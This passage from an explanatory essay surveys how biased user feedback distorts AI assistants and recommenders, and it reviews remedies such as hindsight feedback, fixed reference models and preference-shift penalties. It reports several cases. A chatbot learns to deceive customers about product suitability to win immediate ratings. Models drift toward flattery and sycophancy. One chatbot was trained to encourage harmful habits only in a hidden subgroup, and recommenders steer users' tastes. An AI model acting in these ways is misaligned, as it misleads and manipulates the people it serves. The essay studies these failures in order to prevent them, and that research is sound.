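An average can hide a serious problem in a small group of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, and less than 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of the traffic, which lowered the overall rate. At 8%, a grader needs to read only 36 random conversations on relationships and lifestyle for a 95% chance of finding at least one with this potential.

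Splitting the results also helps to explain trends. Among the rated conversations in the same study, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase. The people who give ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, such as broken spreadsheet formulas, fewer people have a reason to leave a rating, and personal conversations may make up more of those that are still rated.

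But the developer has to think of the right groups to check. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged harmful habits in users whose favourite colour was red, and few developers would check for that. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer compares 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level and nothing is wrong with any of them, there is still an 87% chance that at least one will look unusual. Rechecking suspicious results on new data removes most false alarms. Splitting results by vulnerability poses a harder problem, because it requires sensitive information that users may reasonably not want the company to collect.

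### What exploration costs

Exploration can prevent a system from dropping a good option after a few unlucky tests. In the earlier example, one style of answer pleases 60% of users and another pleases 70%. Suppose the system shows the style with the better record 95% of the time and picks one at random the other 5%. Once it knows which style is better, half of the random picks still go to the worse one, so the cost is

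0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 satisfied users per 100

A system stuck with the worse style loses 10 satisfied users per 100, 40 times as many as exploration does. With exploration, the system shows the neglected style in 2.5% of conversations, so after 4,000 conversations it has about 100 ratings of that style, which is usually enough to reveal the mistake. The developer also knows the probability of each random choice, so it can use inverse propensity weighting without guessing the propensities.

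The harm that exploration can do depends on the worst answer the system might show. A slightly dull answer does little damage, but a random choice between safe and dangerous advice about medication could do a great deal. Developers should explore only among answers that have passed their other checks. Like any extra testing, exploration can't correct biased ratings.

### Growing the pool and limiting repeats

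If people's tastes shift a little each time they see an item, developers can limit the effect by capping how often the system shows each item to a user. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a cap requires a steady supply of new items, because a system that keeps recommending from a fixed pool will eventually exceed the cap for at least one item. If the system shows five items at a time and each user may see an item at most 20 times, it needs at least one new item for every four sets of recommendations.

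A large fixed pool of items only delays the problem. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the UCB algorithm, which tries every unseen item first, hardly changed the user's interests over 5,000 steps when it had 10,000 items to choose from. They expect the change to speed up eventually. This evidence comes from theory and simulations in which items don't influence one another.

For real users, the limit has to apply to the right category. A person drawn into conspiracy theories can watch a different video about them every day, which a limit on repeating individual videos would not prevent. Limiting each subject would prevent it, but would also stop someone from watching a chess lesson every day. In a chatbot, the repeated item might be a compliment or a style of reply, which is even harder to count.

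### Holding the reference fixed and stopping early

Keeping the original reference model limits how far repeated training can spread a habit, as in the earlier example where flattery stayed at 15% of answers instead of reaching 94%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several ways of carrying a model from one round of training to the next. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model chose the better one in place of a human rater. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices and then trained the language model. The large reward model's score counted as the true quality of the answers.

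In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model had moved too far from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues got the best results in later rounds by restarting each time from the original model and training the reward model on all the choices collected so far. When they instead continued from the latest model, quality had collapsed again by the second round and never recovered. A blend of old and new versions improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

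Restarting discards what the language model learned in earlier rounds, and training on all past choices takes longer each time. With the best methods, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the reward model still had some exploitable errors after four. The simulated rater in this experiment was right by definition, so new ratings could correct the reward model's errors. If real raters like flattery, their new ratings will favor it too, and restarting won't remove it.

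Stopping training early helps because badly overtrained models are hard to repair. The developer saves several versions during training and has experts compare each with the original. If the experts prefer the successive versions 55%, 61% and 57% of the time while the reward model's score keeps rising, the developer should keep the second version. Meta's aim of holding the win rate below 65% is a similar but rougher rule. Since the chosen version may have scored best partly by luck, the final test should use fresh prompts.

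### Using complaints to find failures

A thumbs-down can show developers which answers to review, even if it makes a poor training reward. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a post on the practitioner's blog tianpan.co, points out that people click thumbs-down both when an answer is wrong and when it is right but unwelcome, such as a correct estimate of a large tax bill. Training on both kinds of click together teaches the model to soften correct answers.

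Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers with a thumbs-down, and experts who check 200 of them find that 50 were correct. Using all 1,000 as bad examples would push the model away from about 250 correct answers. The developer can instead turn the wrong answers into test questions and into training examples with corrected answers. For the correct answers that users disliked, the developer may want to change the tone but keep the content.

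The best evidence for sorting complaints comes from Peng and colleagues, whose reward model became far better at recognising proper refusals after they corrected users' complaints about such refusals. Sorting takes skilled work, although a model can do part of it. It also finds only the failures that users notice and report, so it misses false answers that users are happy with.

### Predicting what users would say in a survey

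Stray argues that biased loops arise because clicks and other signs of engagement don't match what people need. The remedy is to keep collecting a different signal, such as survey answers about whether an item was worth the user's time. Surveys are too slow and expensive to cover every item, so YouTube and Facebook train models to predict how each user would answer. Their recommendation systems use these predictions alongside predicted clicks.

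Suppose 30% of users would click on an article with a sensational headline, and 20% of those would say it was worth their time. Another article has a plainer headline, and 15% would click on it, but 80% of those would say it was worth their time. Ranking by clicks puts the sensational article first, while ranking by the share of users who both click and value the article puts the plainer one first, with 12% against 6%.

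Survey answers are scarce, depend on the wording of the question and reflect respondents' biases. A system trained on predicted answers can also exploit errors in those predictions, as it can with any reward model. Stray proposed these ideas for intelligence work and didn't test them.

Stray considers settings that let users correct the system themselves a weaker remedy. Few people adjust such settings, and those whose beliefs have shifted may see nothing to correct. Intelligence analysts face a further difficulty because their interests also influence which information their agency collects. If a system keeps showing an analyst reports about one threat, the agency may gather more about that threat and less about others, and changing the ranking later can't supply the missing reports.

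### Feedback with hindsight

Asking users about outcomes can improve training as well as detection, but waiting for real outcomes takes time. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. In their main set-up, training has four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A second model, which acts as the world, reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's needs.
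3. A simulated judge compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. The chatbot learns from these choices, either through a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, the judge and the world. Each setting had 10,000 training examples.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes will happen, and the chatbot can change that belief. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The television on offer has a 20% chance of being suitable. An honest chatbot tells the customer this, and the customer doesn't buy. A dishonest one convinces the customer that the chance is 90%.

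| | Honest chatbot | Dishonest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value the customer expects | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average value after the outcome | 0 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

The lie earns a positive reward under immediate feedback but a negative one under hindsight feedback. The simulation doesn't need to be perfect. If it puts the chance at 30%, the lie still earns −0.4. Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome through persuasion, as long as the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. But a large enough error in the simulation can still result in a reward for lying. If the simulation puts the chance at 60%, persuading the customer to buy earns 0.2.

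The researchers also tried the method for restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. In both, training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but made them worse off, while training with hindsight made them better off. In the experiment with real shoppers, the assistant trained with hindsight also led to far fewer regrets.

Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. After the model was trained with hindsight on shopping alone, its average score on a set of tests for false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but it was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed much less, from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and 0.700 without it. These figures have no margins of error, so the differences in sycophancy may be due to chance.

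A computer can easily simulate whether a television has a certain resolution, but simulating whether an apology will mend a friendship would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated chains of events need other methods. Developers can instead collect real outcomes, but these arrive slowly and from only some users. *Who's in Charge?* suggests training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time, but it doesn't test either suggestion.

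### Penalties for agreement and for changed tastes

A developer can also subtract points for an unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief. According to *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fein and colleagues tried to penalise such agreement in 2026 and the model began to disagree with everything. This account is second-hand, but the failure is plausible because a model that always disagrees avoids the penalty without distinguishing true beliefs from false ones.

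Another penalty discourages a system from changing what people want. A recommender that aims for long-term engagement can gain by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest judging each item by three sets of tastes and adding up the results:

- the user's present tastes
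- the tastes the user had at the start
- the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers call natural

Suppose a system turns a gardener into a fan of angry political videos. The videos are worth 9 by the user's new tastes, 1 by the original ones and 2 by the natural ones, for a total of 12. If the system had kept recommending gardening, the values might have been 6, 6 and 5, for a total of 17. A system that scores videos only by present tastes would recommend the angry videos, even though gardening has the higher total.

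Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users. The short-term systems tried to please users at each step, and the long-term ones planned ahead.

| System | Present tastes | Original tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-term, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
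| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-term system, the penalty reduced engagement, measured by present tastes, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company might not accept losing 30% of its engagement. The higher total is partly automatic because the system trained on that total. Better evidence for the penalty is that users' tastes stayed closer to where they would have been otherwise.

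In practice, nobody can observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users saw and chose. When they used this model to train the long-term system, the penalty still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52. But they had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They also assumed they knew roughly how tastes lead to choices, and real people may not follow that pattern.

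### Which changes are illegitimate?

People often change for good reasons. Someone might discover opera through a recommendation, or lose interest in gambling after talking with a chatbot. Penalizing a system for moving users away from their original tastes discourages both changes. Carroll and colleagues treat their two comparisons as examples of changes that are probably safe, and acknowledge that no such list is likely to be complete, so the system will also avoid some harmless or welcome changes.

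Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard either. If most of the available videos are angry, a user who sees a random selection may become angrier, and the method will count that change as natural.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the underlying problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores each step. In this model, a person's reward function can change, and the system's actions can influence it, so the same step can have different values under the earlier and later functions. A gambler might rate a conversation about quitting 2 out of 10 before it changes their mind and 9 afterwards. Someone drawn into a cult might give the same two ratings to a conversation about joining. A developer who always uses the later rating would therefore approve both conversations, and one who always uses the earlier rating would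 reject both.

*Who's in Charge?* defines an interaction as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less consistent with their values. This test doesn't treat every change as suspect. By its standard, the recovering gambler may have gained and the cult member probably lost. But developers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they still have to decide whose account of those values to believe.

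### Matching remedies to distortions

A remedy for one distortion may do nothing about another. For example, correcting for where answers appear on the screen doesn't reduce the effect of flattery, because users can prefer a flattering answer in either position. Reweighting ratings also can't supply a judgement that users were unable to make. If no user noticed that an assistant lied about a booking, giving their ratings more weight won't reveal the lie.

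| Distortion | Check | Remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Ask a random sample for ratings | Inverse propensity weighting | People who never answer |
| Leniency bias | Compare with private answers or interviews | Describe the scale in words, or use side-by-side choices | Extra generosity towards a warm or famous model |
| Position bias | Swap the order at random | Random order and a correction for position | Lost information from people who don't compare |
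| Length, formatting and confident tone | Blind expert grading | Style control and fact-checking | Separating style from real merit |
| Sycophancy | Test cases where the user is wrong, and ask again later | Feedback with hindsight | Users who keep a false belief, and people outside the conversation |
| Harm to a vulnerable minority | Split results by group and screen for rare cases | Filter training data and test with realistic user profiles | Subtler manipulation that the filter allows |
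| A good option that the system dropped too soon | Show it at random | Continued exploration | Ratings that favour the wrong option |
| Dissatisfied users leaving | Track departures by group and survey people who left | Give more weight to the worst-served users | Careless or malicious raters who gain influence |
| A habit that grows with each round | Compare each version with the original | Fixed reference, restarts and early stopping | A bias that every new set of ratings repeats |
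| Changing tastes | Compare with users who get random recommendations | Limits on repeats and penalties for changes | Which changes are legitimate |
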